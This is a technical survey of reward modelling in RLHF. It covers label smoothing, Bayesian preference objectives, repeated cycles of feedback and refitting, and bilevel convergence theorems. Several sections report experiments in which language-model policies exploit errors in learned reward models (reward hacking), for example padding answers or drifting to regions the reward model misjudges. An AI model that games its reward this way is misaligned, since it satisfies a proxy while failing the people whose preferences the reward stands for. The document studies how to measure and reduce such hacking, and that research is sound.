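There is evidence that smoothing improves accuracy. *GRAM* (2025) reports that its own form of smoothing raised a generative reward model's accuracy from 68.4% to 70.6% on one test and from 82.1% to 83.6% on another. Standard smoothing raised it by only 0.7 and 0.4 points. It is less clear whether smoothing reduces reward hacking. *RRPO* (2025) uses label smoothing against hacking in a model that produces emotional speech, but combines it with two other regularisers, so the effect of smoothing alone is unknown.

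Soft labels can also carry information, as when 70% of annotators prefer an answer and the label is 0.7. A tie is the simplest case. Its label is 1/2, and the loss is lowest when the reward gap is zero. InstructGPT's developers discarded ties. *SoliReward* (2025) trains a reward model for generated videos on both ties and wins. Including ties barely changed the reward model's accuracy, but the video generator trained on it performed better. The reward model also separated the top-ranked videos less sharply, which may have reduced the influence of small, spurious differences on the generator's training. This is evidence that ties helped the policy in a way that benchmark accuracy would have missed, although gentler policy updates could also explain part of the improvement.

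### A Bayesian objective with a finite optimum

Hong, Tang and Wang make the optimum finite by treating the probability z that one answer beats another as uncertain. Their reward model takes a few example comparisons in its prompt, so users can change its criteria without retraining it. It outputs a utility and a confidence score for each answer. The difference between the two utilities sets the mean of a beta distribution over z, and the two confidence scores together set how narrow that distribution is.

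The loss is the average of −log z under this distribution, plus λ times its KL divergence from a fixed prior. This penalty applies to the reward model's beliefs and is separate from the KL penalty on the policy. With a uniform prior, the two terms combine into λ times the KL divergence from a beta distribution with parameters 1 + 1/λ and 1, plus a constant. The loss is therefore smallest when the model's distribution equals that one, which gives the preferred answer a mean probability of

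(1 + 1/λ)/(2 + 1/λ).

For λ = 1, the fitted win probability is 2/3, the standard Bayesian estimate after one win. For λ = 0.1, it is 11/12, as if the same answer had won ten times, and the utility gap is ln 11, about 2.40. Hong, Tang and Wang divide λ by the number of examples in the prompt, so with 16 examples the gap rises to 5.1, but it stays finite in every case.

As with label smoothing, the limitation is that the optimum depends on λ and the prior, but not on how often people compared the two answers. With λ = 0.1, a single unlucky comparison still puts arm 3 above arm 1 by 2.40.

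An ablation suggests that the penalty improves calibration. Hong, Tang and Wang reversed a varying share of the example comparisons and checked whether the model reversed its own preferences equally often. With 16 examples, the average error was 0.27 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained with examples and 0.25 for the new loss without the penalty. Adding a fixed penalty to the new loss reduced the error to 0.14.

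They did not measure reward hacking. On a mathematics test, a policy trained with their reward model solved 53.8% of the problems, compared with 51.4% for a Bradley–Terry reward model and 50.4% for a program that checked the answers. With λ = 0.5 instead of 0.1, the figure was 50.2%. Their reward model and the Bradley–Terry model had different base models, and theirs was also given eight worked examples, so the loss alone may not explain the difference. The finite optimum also does not limit the reward the policy received, which was the utility multiplied by a function of the confidence. The theorem fixes only the difference between two utilities, and adding the same constant to both can change which of the two rewards is larger.

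### Penalising the size of the reward

Hong, Tang and Wang note that earlier Bayesian versions of the model often placed a Gaussian prior on the scores themselves. This is equivalent to a penalty on the squared scores, which can restore the right order in the three-armed example because it responds to the amount of evidence. The table shows the fitted gap when one answer wins every comparison with another:

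| Method | 1 win | 10 wins | 100 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| One gradient step of size 0.1 on the total loss | 0.05 | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Bayesian objective, λ = 0.1 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Total loss plus ½Δ² | 0.40 | 1.63 | 3.36 |

The squared penalty biases the reward model towards equal scores even when the evidence is strong, and developers have to choose the penalty's strength. Iterative Data Smoothing reduces to this penalty for linear reward models, so an obvious experiment would be to compare the two on a neural network. If the penalty worked as well, developers would not need to rewrite any labels.

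Most answers in language-model data appear in only one comparison, so a penalty on the scores can affect well-supported and unsupported gaps differently only through the features that answers share.

In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) regularise those shared features by adding a second output that predicts numerical ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. They train both outputs on top of the same network. The ratings give the network finite targets, although nothing directly limits the Bradley–Terry score. The reward model also comes to depend on which qualities the annotators rated.

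The experiment tested reward hacking directly, using a larger gold reward model and prompts from a different source than the training data. One of the baselines, GRM, regularises the reward model by also training it to generate text. With GRM, the gold score rose during PPO but fell in best-of-n sampling as n increased to 405. With the joint model, the gold score rose in both tests, even when only the Bradley–Terry output supplied the reward. The extra information in the ratings may explain this improvement as much as regularisation does, and the experiment used only one base model, with 2 billion parameters. GRM's results also show that a regulariser can pass one test of reward hacking and fail another.

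## Does repeating feedback, refitting and policy training settle down?

In simulations, repeating the cycle raises the policy's true reward for about three rounds, then the reward levels off and some reward hacking remains. A theorem guarantees that the reward model converges if each refit changes the next round's data only slightly, but neural reward models don't meet its conditions. Keeping the comparisons from every earlier round stabilizes the cycle more than any other choice researchers have tested.

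### One round as a function

In each round, the current policy answers a set of prompts, people compare the answers, and developers refit the reward model and retrain the policy on its scores. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) defines an extreme version that refits after every comparison, using all the comparisons so far. Developers of language models usually collect thousands of comparisons before refitting.

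One round of the cycle changes the reward model's parameters from θ to G(θ). A fixed point is a θ for which G(θ) = θ. At a fixed point, the reward model is already the best fit to comparisons of answers from the policy trained on it, so another round changes nothing.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies such fixed points for any model whose predictions affect the data it is later refitted on. In the paper's example, a bank charges a higher interest rate to applicants it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default.

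The definition assumes that the same reward model always leads to the same data. This is roughly true if developers restart the policy from the same checkpoint in every round. If they continue from the latest policy instead, its next answers depend on all earlier rounds, and a fixed point has to leave both the reward model and the policy unchanged.

### When repeated refitting converges

The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues uses three constants:

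- The sensitivity ε limits how much the data respond. Moving the parameters by a distance of 1 moves the data distribution by at most ε, measured by how far probability has to travel on average to turn one distribution into the other.
- The smoothness K limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes when a data point or the parameters change.
- The strong convexity γ is the least curvature of the loss in any direction.

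For any two starting points θ and θ′, one round then gives

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εK/γ)·‖θ − θ′‖.

Changing the parameters by a distance δ moves the data by at most εδ. This changes the gradient at the old minimum by at most Kεδ. Since the curvature is at least γ, the new minimum is at most Kεδ/γ from the old one. If ε < γ/K, each round therefore shrinks the distance between any two starting points, so there is exactly one fixed point, and the reward model approaches it at a linear rate. With εK/γ = 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold.

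This version assumes unlimited data in each round. With finite samples, the theorem guarantees only that the parameters come close to the fixed point, and the number of samples it requires grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

### A cycle that settles and one that doesn't

Suppose answers differ only in their length y, measured in standard deviations from the average under the reference policy. The true reward is 0.1·(y − y²/2), so people prefer longer answers up to a peak at y = 1. The reward model's score is w·y, which cannot represent this peak because it can only rise or fall steadily with length.

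If the lengths under the reference policy follow a normal distribution, the formula for the ideal policy gives another normal distribution with the same spread and mean m = w/β. When preferences are weak, the Bradley–Terry fit is close to a least-squares fit of the reward gaps. The fitted w is then the average slope of the true reward over the policy's answers, which is 0.1·(1 − m). One full round therefore changes the policy's mean length to

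m_next = 0.1·(1 − m)/β.

Each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by 0.1/β and reverses its sign. The cycle converges if β is above 0.1 and not otherwise:

| Round | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.05, all rounds pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 1 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0 | −10 | 0.67 |
| Fixed point | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

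With β = 0.05, the reward model learns in round 1 that longer is better, and the policy overshoots the ideal length. The new comparisons then favour shorter answers, and the policy overshoots further in the other direction. The least-squares approximation is poor for very long or very short answers, so the size of the later swings is only illustrative. A weaker KL penalty causes the instability because the policy's mean moves by 1/β, the sensitivity in this example, for every unit of w.

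Pooling the comparisons from all rounds stops the swings, because by round k the latest policy supplies only 1/k of the data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a similar result for a fixed mixture, in which a share α of the data does not respond to the model. The factor εK/γ is then multiplied by 1 − α. In the length example, pooling eventually converges for every β, but at β = 0.01 the swings grow for five rounds before they shrink.

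The instability also depends on the reward model being too simple. If it had a second weight for y², it could match the true reward exactly. With enough comparisons, the best fit would then be the same whichever policy supplied the answers, and the reward model would settle after one round at any β. The theorem does not reflect this because it covers the worst case.

### Stable does not mean good

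In the length example, the fixed point is also the mean length that maximizes the true reward minus the KL penalty. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that fixed points in general can be far from optimal, although Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance by a multiple of ε/γ.

Even that bound implies little about how good the policy is. "Optimal" here means that the reward model has the lowest possible loss on the data that results from using it. A reward model could achieve a low loss by steering the policy towards answers that are easy to compare, whether or not they are good.

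### What the Bradley–Terry loss lacks

Perdomo and colleagues prove that without strong convexity, the cycle can fail to converge however small the sensitivity is. Their counterexample has a single parameter θ between −1 and 1, a loss of K·z·θ and data at z = εθ. Because z has the same sign as the current θ, refitting moves a positive θ to −1 and a negative θ to 1, so the parameter alternates between −1 and 1 forever.

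The unregularised Bradley–Terry loss has the same weakness at large gaps, where its curvature falls towards zero. On separable data it has no finite best fit, so G(θ) does not exist.

Limiting the size of the weights helps only a little. Suppose a linear reward has 100 features, each answer's feature vector has length at most 1, and the weight vector has length at most 3. Even with the best possible coverage, the standard bounds on curvature and smoothness guarantee convergence only for a sensitivity below about 0.00004. Coverage also gets worse as the policy concentrates on fewer kinds of answers, which reduces the curvature γ further.

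A penalty of (α/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², where θ₀ is a fixed starting point, raises the curvature of any convex loss to at least α. Perdomo and colleagues use this to restore convergence when ε < 1. They need that restriction because they use one constant, K, to bound how fast the gradient changes with both the parameters and the data. Only the bound for the data is needed to prove convergence, and the penalty doesn't change it, so α > εK is enough for any ε.

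In the length example with β = 0.05, a penalty that shrinks every fitted w to a quarter of its value makes the cycle converge, but the mean length settles at 0.33 instead of 0.67. Raising β to 0.2 has exactly the same effect.

The loss isn't convex for neural networks. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, measured the curvature of a small reward model's loss at 81 points during a simulated cycle. The curvature was negative in at least one direction at every point, and the lowest value was −10.2. A quadratic penalty would need a coefficient above 10 to make the loss convex at all of these points.

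Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, argue that PPO generally violates the sensitivity condition, because a small change in the reward can greatly change the best policy. For the exact KL-penalised policy with a smooth reward model, the sensitivity is finite but of order 1/β. Their experiments use β = 0.0001, so it would be around 10,000. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that repeated refitting is not guaranteed to converge when any of the three conditions fails. It can still converge without that guarantee, so whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

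### Four rounds with a known true reward

Wolf and colleagues ran the most systematic experiment on the cycle. They used AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions and tools for simulating human feedback, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the reward models had 70 million. In each of four rounds, the policy answered 1,000 instructions twice and the gold model labelled the pairs. The researchers then trained a new reward model for five epochs and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran most settings with eight random seeds and one with four.

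They varied three things:

| Choice | Options | Outcome by round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | All rounds pooled; an equal sample from each round; latest round only | Pooling did best, and sampling was slightly better than the latest round alone |
| Which reward models to use | Latest; average or minimum of all scores; one model with averaged weights | Little difference with 70 million parameters |
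| Where the policy starts | Original fine-tuned model; latest policy; a point between the last start and the latest policy | The original model was the most reliable start |

In the first round, the policy's gold score collapsed once its KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200, and the score ended below zero. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive beyond that divergence for every way of choosing the comparisons, provided the policy restarted from the original model. Pooling helped most clearly at KL divergences between 50 and 200.

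Pooling also gave the reward model up to four times as many comparisons, which reduces reward hacking even without repetition. A control with 4,000 comparisons of the original policy's answers would separate the effect of more data from the effect of repetition. The version trained only on the latest round comes closest to a fair test of fresh data, because it used 1,000 instructions in both the first round and the fourth. It improved substantially, so comparing the current policy's answers helps. The sampled version also kept the amount of data constant and did only slightly better than the latest round alone. Most of the advantage of pooling therefore probably came from having more comparisons.

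Combining reward models worked better when the models were larger. By the fourth round, averaging the scores of reward models with 160 million parameters, or taking the minimum score, worked almost as well as pooling the data. Both methods require running every earlier reward model during policy training.

Starting each round from the latest policy was the riskiest choice. Policies that had exploited the reward model in one round did not recover in the next. After they exploited it again in the second round, their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the answers. Starting from a point between the previous starting policy and the latest one improved results steadily on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

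Improvements became small after about three rounds. With pooled data and a fresh start for each policy, the average learned and gold scores moved closer together every round but never met. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of learned and gold rewards and found a problem that the averages did not fully show. In every round, the distributions moved apart again once the policy had drifted far enough. Four rounds with one small policy are not enough to tell a fixed point from slow progress.

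### Collecting feedback while the policy trains

Christiano and colleagues, who built the first deep-learning system of this kind, tested a version that collected all its comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. It did poorly because the reward model captured only part of the true reward and the policy moved into situations that the early clips didn't cover. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so volleys repeated endlessly. Their full system gathered comparisons throughout training but at a falling rate, so that the reward model was useful early and could still adapt later.

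*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared these schedules on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, using a larger reward model trained on real human feedback to simulate the raters. One version collected all its labels on responses from the original policy. A periodic version retrained the reward model and the policy from scratch after every 25,600 comparisons, or about eight times for 200,000. An online version updated both after every 64 comparisons. When the online version also chose pairs on which the reward was uncertain, it needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the version that collected 200,000 in advance.

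Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online algorithms "tank" after some number of batches, even though new feedback keeps arriving. Lowering the learning rate only delayed the collapse. The policy update weights each answer by its predicted chance of beating another answer, minus one half. Adding a small positive constant to this weight prevented the collapse. The constant changes the policy update and not the reward model, so at least some failures of the cycle seem to come from how the policy learns.

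A reward model can also change during policy training without any new labels. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, add a small module to the reward model that takes the policy's internal representation of each answer as input. After every policy update, they treat the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt as a preference pair. They train only the new module and the final scoring layer on these pairs, mainly with the Bradley–Terry loss.

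With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an AI-judged benchmark, from 28.4% to 34.5%. Updating only the scoring layer of an ordinary reward model in the same way gave 31.0%. The new reward model matched 78.6% of held-out preference labels, compared with 72.3% for the original.

This cycle differs from one with human feedback because the reward model supplies its own labels. If it wrongly scores a padded answer highest, the Bradley–Terry step widens that answer's lead. Only the features that answers share, including the policy's representations, can correct the mistake. Huang and colleagues found that rewards and KL divergence both rose further than with the fixed reward model. They interpret this as evidence of resistance to reward hacking, but did not track a gold score during training.

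*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reuses the old human labels instead of self-made ones. At several stages of policy training, it refits the reward model with more weight on comparisons whose answers the current policy is more likely to produce. The policy ended with a higher reward than under standard PPO, which stopped improving early. Part of the benefit of repetition may therefore come from fitting the reward model to the answers the current policy tends to produce, rather than from new information, although reweighting cannot help with answers that nobody has compared.

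### Longer runs and larger models

The longest public record comes from Meta's social chatbots. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions, each built with newly collected feedback and retrained 70-billion-parameter reward models. Meta released eight of them to users and measured each in a seven-day randomised test. Seven of the eight increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on one measure.

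These results do not isolate the effect of repetition, because Nie and colleagues took other steps against reward hacking. They filtered out pairs whose answers differed too much in length or number of emojis, and judged new versions partly with a second reward model that did not supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Engagement is also a poor substitute for true reward, since people may use a chatbot more even if its answers are no better. The questions put to annotators changed between versions, so the cycle had no constant target to settle on.

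A smaller experiment suggests that four rounds can be too few to judge. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) studies an unwanted bias that enters the preference data through the policy's own answers. In each new round, GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 2,560 prompts, and these comparisons were added to all the earlier data. The policy restarted from the original model each time. The bias grew about as much in the second and third rounds as in the first. It grew more slowly in the fourth, and repetition largely suppressed it only in the fifth. The policies with less bias also improved less in overall win rate.

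### Does repetition remove reward hacking or move it?

In the optimistic view, each round exposes answers that exploit the reward model's errors, people mark those answers down, and fewer exploitable errors remain. The narrowing gap between learned and gold scores in Wolf and colleagues' experiment supports this view.

Gauthier and colleagues argue that the cycle can fail to settle down. A reward model's score is the true reward plus an error, and policy training raises both. By the time new comparisons correct the error in one region, the policy has moved to another where the reward model is still wrong. They call this alignment collapse and propose policy training that accounts for the policy's effect on the next refit, which turns the cycle into a nested optimization problem.

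Their simulation shows when this happens. The policy chose points in a ten-dimensional space, and the true reward had a single sharp peak. The reward model was a network with two layers of 32 neurons, trained on true scores instead of comparisons. In each of 4,000 rounds, it received five new points and trained on the latest 50. The policy first approached the peak and then drifted away. A memory of 500 points did not reliably prevent the drift. Keeping every point brought the policy close to the peak, and so did enlarging the layers to 256 neurons while keeping the short memory.

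Both remedies match the length example, where pooling the data or using a reward model that could represent the true reward stopped the swings. A reward model fitted only to recent data can lose what it learned about an old exploit, and the policy can then return to that exploit. A reward model that is too small must get some region wrong, and each refit changes which region that is.

On this evidence, repetition mostly moves reward hacking elsewhere when developers discard old comparisons or use a reward model that is too simple. It does reduce hacking when they pool the data and use a large enough reward model, but this may take more rounds than most experiments run. Repetition cannot remove errors that the raters share, because every round of labels repeats them.

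## What is proved for methods that train the reward model and the policy together?

Several theorems prove convergence for methods that train the reward model and the policy as one nested problem. Most guarantee only convergence to a stationary point, and none of the papers tests its assumptions on a language model. Even an exact solution of the nested problem can achieve a lower true reward than the fixed point of ordinary repeated refitting.

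### The nested problem and its gradient

In the repeated cycle, each refit takes the policy's current answers as given. A nested, or bilevel, method chooses the reward parameters θ while allowing for the answers that the resulting policy will produce. Let J(θ, π) be the policy's objective, which is its expected learned reward minus the KL penalty. Let F(θ, π) be the expected Bradley–Terry loss on comparisons of answers from π. The problem is to minimise

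Φ(θ) = F(θ, π*(θ)), where π*(θ) is the policy that maximises J(θ, π).

By the chain rule,

dΦ/dθ = ∂F/∂θ + (∂F/∂π)·(dπ*/dθ).

The first term is how changing θ affects the loss on the current answers. The second is how changing θ affects the loss through the policy, since a different reward leads to a different policy, whose answers may be easier or harder to predict. Stagewise fitting drops the second term because it treats the comparisons as fixed data. Methods that alternate small updates of the two models usually drop it too.

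The length example from the previous section shows what this changes. There the reward model's score is w·y for an answer of length y, the policy's mean length is m = w/β, and the true reward peaks at y = 1. For weak preferences, the expected loss is approximately

F(w, m) = 0.693 + w²/4 − 0.05·w·(1 − m).

With m held fixed, the slope is w/2 − 0.05·(1 − m), and setting it to zero gives the ordinary refit, w = 0.1·(1 − m). F rises by 0.05·w per unit of m, and m rises by 1/β per unit of w, so the policy's response adds 0.05·w/β to the slope. At β = 0.05, the ordinary cycle has its fixed point at w = 0.033 and m = 0.67. The slope with m held fixed is zero there, but the policy's response adds 0.033, so gradient descent on the nested problem keeps lowering w until m reaches 0.40.

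The response dπ*/dθ is 1/β in this example. For a neural policy, the usual formula for it contains the inverse of the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of J with respect to the policy's parameters. Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) point out in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* that a network with 2.6 million parameters has a Hessian with about 7 × 10¹² entries, too many for their GPU to store.

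### A second policy instead of second derivatives

Penalty methods replace the Hessian with a second policy. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, use a form that two groups introduced in 2023:

Φₛ(θ) = minimum over π of F(θ, π) + [J(θ, π*(θ)) − J(θ, π)]/s.

Here π need not be the best policy for the reward, but every unit of J that it falls short adds 1/s to the objective. Let πₛ be the policy that attains the minimum. The gradient of Φₛ is then

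∂F/∂θ at πₛ + (1/s)·(average of ∇r under π* − average of ∇r under πₛ),

where ∇r is the gradient of an answer's score with respect to θ. Only first derivatives appear, because π* and πₛ are each optimal for their own objective, so small changes in them have no first-order effect.

At the cycle's fixed point in the length example with β = 0.05 and s = 0.1, the mean length is 0.6667 under π* and 0.6633 under πₛ. The difference divided by s is 0.033, which equals the response term.

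The gradient estimate is noisy because the two averages are nearly equal and dividing by s magnifies any sampling error in their difference. Estimating the difference above with a standard error of 10% would take about 18 million independent answers from each policy, and halving s would quadruple that number. With a larger s, fewer answers are enough, but the gradient is less accurate, with an error proportional to s.

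### The first result for a neural reward model

Gaur, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization*, combine the penalty form with a neural reward model, a parametrised policy and a neural critic. A state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, an action is the next token, and the reward model scores each token between 0 and 1. Their algorithm has three levels of loops:

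1. The innermost loops train the critic, a network that predicts the future reward after each token under the current policy.
2. The middle loop takes K steps with two policies. One learns to raise the learned reward, and the other to raise the learned reward plus a small multiple of the preference objective.
3. The outer loop takes T steps. Each collects B new preference pairs and moves the reward parameters along the penalised gradient.

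The theorem bounds the squared difference between the nested objective and its best value. Leaving out logarithms and the errors of the networks, the bound is of order

1/T² + 1/(s²K²) + 1/(s²n) + 1/B + s²,

where n is the number of sampled steps for each critic fit. Every term falls to ε with s² = ε, T = ε^(−1/2), K = ε^(−1), n = ε^(−2) and B = ε^(−1). The total number of samples, nKT + BKT, is then of order ε^(−7/2). The abstract and the theorem both give this exponent. A line in the introduction gives −3/2, which does not follow from the bound. Because ε is a squared difference, halving the difference itself takes 2⁷, or 128, times as many samples.

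More samples do not remove the error that comes from the policy and critic networks. One part of this error depends on how well the networks can represent what they need to learn. Another part shrinks with the sixth root of the critic's width, so reducing it tenfold requires a critic a million times as wide.

The "global convergence" in the title depends on an assumption called weak gradient domination. It requires a constant μ > 0 such that, for every θ,

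√μ·(distance of the objective from its best value) ≤ length of its gradient.

Near the optimum, this condition is weaker than the PL condition. When the gradient has length 0.01, it guarantees a gap from the optimal value of order 0.01 at most, whereas PL would guarantee order 0.0001. The condition still rules out every stationary point that is not a global optimum. Gaur and colleagues assume it for the nested objective, which includes the policy's response. Their theorem therefore gives a rate of convergence, but it gives no reason to expect that a neural reward model has no suboptimal stationary points.

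Gaur and colleagues also compute win probabilities with the Bradley–Terry formula, but they maximise the average probability of the observed labels, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss uses the average log probability. (The sign of the objective also differs between two of the paper's formulas.) Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B and the reward model gives A a win probability of q. The average probability is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest at q = 1. Maximising it therefore pushes the reward gap to the largest value that the bounded rewards allow, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at a gap of 0.85. A global optimum of this objective can show which answer the majority prefers, but not how large that majority is.

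This choice also makes weak gradient domination harder to satisfy. Suppose people always agree on a pair, the reward gap is the only parameter, and the reward model scores the wrong answer 10 higher than the right one. The objective is almost 1 below its best value, but its slope is only 0.000045, so √μ can be at most about 0.000045. The slope of the Bradley–Terry loss at the same point has a magnitude of nearly 1.

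Another assumption is that the distance between the policy's parameters and the best ones is at most a constant times the gap between the policy's J and the maximum. This fails near a smooth maximum, where the proof relies on it most. Moving a small distance d from the maximum lowers J by only about d², so no constant is large enough. A more plausible version limits the squared distance instead. If the rest of the proof stayed the same, K would rise to ε^(−2) and n to ε^(−4), and the total would be of order ε^(−13/2).

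### Fewer samples, weaker guarantees

Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, use the squared-distance version, which follows from the PL condition they assume for the second policy's objective, J − sF, at every small s. PL also makes the policy updates converge at a linear rate, so the middle loop needs only about log(1/ε) steps. The total falls to order ε^(−3), but ε now stands for the average squared length of the nested gradient. The algorithm therefore approaches a stationary point, which need not be a good fit.

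Two of the three powers of 1/ε come from the noise in the penalty form. Keeping the gradient's error small requires s² = ε, and the sampling error 1/(s²n) then requires n = ε^(−2) samples per outer step. Saxena and colleagues avoid this by using the exact formula for the best regularised policy. For whole answers with a KL penalty, the formula gives

∇log π*(y|x) = [∇r(x, y) − average of ∇r under π*]/β.

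When θ changes, an answer becomes more likely if its score rises by more than the average. The response term is then an average, over pairs of the policy's answers, of the pair's loss times the sum of the two answers' score changes, each minus the average change. Computing this term requires neither a Hessian nor a second policy. Each outer step needs only about ε^(−1) samples, for a total of order ε^(−2).

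This method needs the PL condition only for the policy problem, not for any objective that includes the preference loss, and it uses the actual Bradley–Terry log-likelihood. However, the formula is exact only if the policy network can represent the ideal policy. If it can't, an error remains no matter how many samples the algorithm uses, and so does the critic's error.

These methods work with regularised policies. Zeng and colleagues study the unregularised case, where many policies may be equally good and the PL condition generally fails. They add an entropy bonus, which favours varied actions, and slowly reduce it. A single loop updates the reward parameters, policies and value estimates, with the smallest steps for the reward. After k steps, the smallest expected squared gradient so far is of order k^(−1/10), so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many steps. The rate is this slow because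 the entropy bonus shrinks so gradually that its weight has only halved after a million steps. If the weight stays fixed, the rate improves to k^(−1/3), and halving takes 8 times as many steps. The faster result is probably more relevant to language models, because developers usually want to keep the KL penalty.

### Without the PL condition

If the policy problem doesn't satisfy PL, the policy updates can stop at a point that is not even locally best. *To Solve Bilevel Optimization with Nonconvex Lower Levels, We Need Second-Order Stationarity* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. The upper problem is to minimise (x − 2)² + y², where y should minimise y⁴/4 − xy²/2. For positive x, the best responses are y = √x and y = −√x, and the true solution has x = 1.5 and an upper objective of 1.75. But y = 0 is also a stationary point, and several existing methods converge to y =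 0 and x = 2, where the upper objective is 0. This value is lower than the true solution's only because y = 0 doesn't minimise the lower objective. In reward fitting, the equivalent would be a low preference loss on answers from a policy that is not the best one for the reward.

The remedy adds random noise whenever the lower gradient becomes small, then checks whether the lower objective falls. This finds a second-order stationary point, where the objective doesn't curve downwards in any direction. Such a point is a local minimum if every saddle point has at least one direction of strictly negative curvature. The convergence measure falls like T^(−2/5) after T outer steps. But the number of inner steps grows with each outer step, so halving the measure takes about 6 times as many outer steps and 90 times as many inner ones. The theorem also assumes exact gradients, whereas reward fitting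 has to estimate them from samples.

Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, change the problem by judging the reward by the policy that a fixed, randomised training algorithm returns, so the best policy doesn't have to be unique. One use they name is fitting a reward model and a safety-cost model to preferences when the policy's cost is limited.

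One method gets a gradient without differentiating through training by replacing every reward with a random signal that has the same mean. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, a reward of 0.5 becomes +2 with probability 0.625 and −2 with probability 0.375. The reward parameters then affect training only through these known probabilities, whose derivatives are easy to compute. This adds noise, which accumulates over the whole training run. With the same accuracy ε at both levels, the total is of order ε^(−8).

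In the first row of the table, ε is the squared distance from the best objective value; in the other rows it is a squared gradient, so the first rate is not directly comparable with the rest. The row for Zhang and colleagues counts gradient steps instead of samples.

| Result | Main assumption | Limit | Cost | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaur and colleagues, 2024 | Weak gradient domination, including for the nested objective | Global optimum | ε^(−7/2) | None in the main text |
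| Gaur and colleagues, 2025 | PL for the policy objective combined with the preference loss | Stationary point | ε^(−3) | Simulated robots |
| Zeng and colleagues, entropy bonus removed gradually | PL that weakens with the bonus; finite states | Stationary point of the unregularised problem | ε^(−10) | Grid world |
| Zeng and colleagues, entropy bonus fixed | PL; finite states | Stationary point of the regularised problem | ε^(−3) | Grid world |
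| Saxena and colleagues | PL for the policy problem only | Stationary point, up to network errors | ε^(−2) | Simulated walker and cheetah |
| Zhang and colleagues | No PL; strict saddle points; exact gradients | Stationary point with a locally best response | ε^(−13/2) | Data selection for a language model |
| Saxena and Aggarwal | No PL; a safe policy always exists | Stationary point for the policy actually returned | ε^(−8) | None in the main text |

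### Rewards learned from demonstrations

Zeng and colleagues cite a stronger result for neural rewards, but it applies to expert demonstrations rather than preference data. It comes from a 2025 analysis by Ruijia Zhang and co-authors of inverse reinforcement learning, where an expert demonstrates good behaviour and the algorithm looks for a reward whose best policy would behave the same way. Their algorithm updates the reward slowly and the policy quickly in a single loop. With sufficiently large networks of certain kinds, it reaches a globally optimal reward and policy.

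Demonstrations make the nested problem simpler. Suppose the aim is to maximise the likelihood of the expert's answers under π*. By the formula for ∇log π*, the gradient is

(average of ∇r over the expert's answers − average of ∇r under π*)/β.

This gradient raises the scores of the expert's answers relative to the policy's own, and it already accounts for how the policy responds to a change in the reward. The expert's answers stay the same when the reward changes, but the pairs people see in comparisons do not, so the global guarantee does not carry over to comparisons.

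### Do the assumptions fit a language model?

One assumption fails for language models because different parameters can give the same policy. The 2024 proof requires every small change in the policy's parameters to change its output probabilities by some positive minimum amount. In a transformer, doubling the value weights of an attention head and halving its output weights leaves every probability unchanged, which violates this requirement. The proof by Saxena and colleagues requires an invertible Hessian at the best policy, which the same redundancy rules out.

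The problem already appears in the finite setting of Zeng and colleagues, who assume an invertible Hessian for a softmax policy. Such a policy turns a table of numbers into probabilities. Adding the same constant to all the numbers for one state leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue and isn't invertible. Fixing one number per state would remove this redundancy. The proofs as written don't allow for redundant parameters, though these may do no harm in practice, since the answers stay the same.

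The PL condition is harder to judge. Zeng and colleagues note that it holds for finite problems with an entropy bonus if training can start from any state and the policy gives every action a minimum probability. The known constant is proportional to the square of the smallest starting probability times the square of the smallest action probability. For ten-token answers and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 2 × 10⁴² partial answers. Even if training were equally likely to start from each partial answer and every token were equally likely, the product would be below 10^(−90). A constant that small gives no useful guarantee, although the true constant along a real training run could be much larger.

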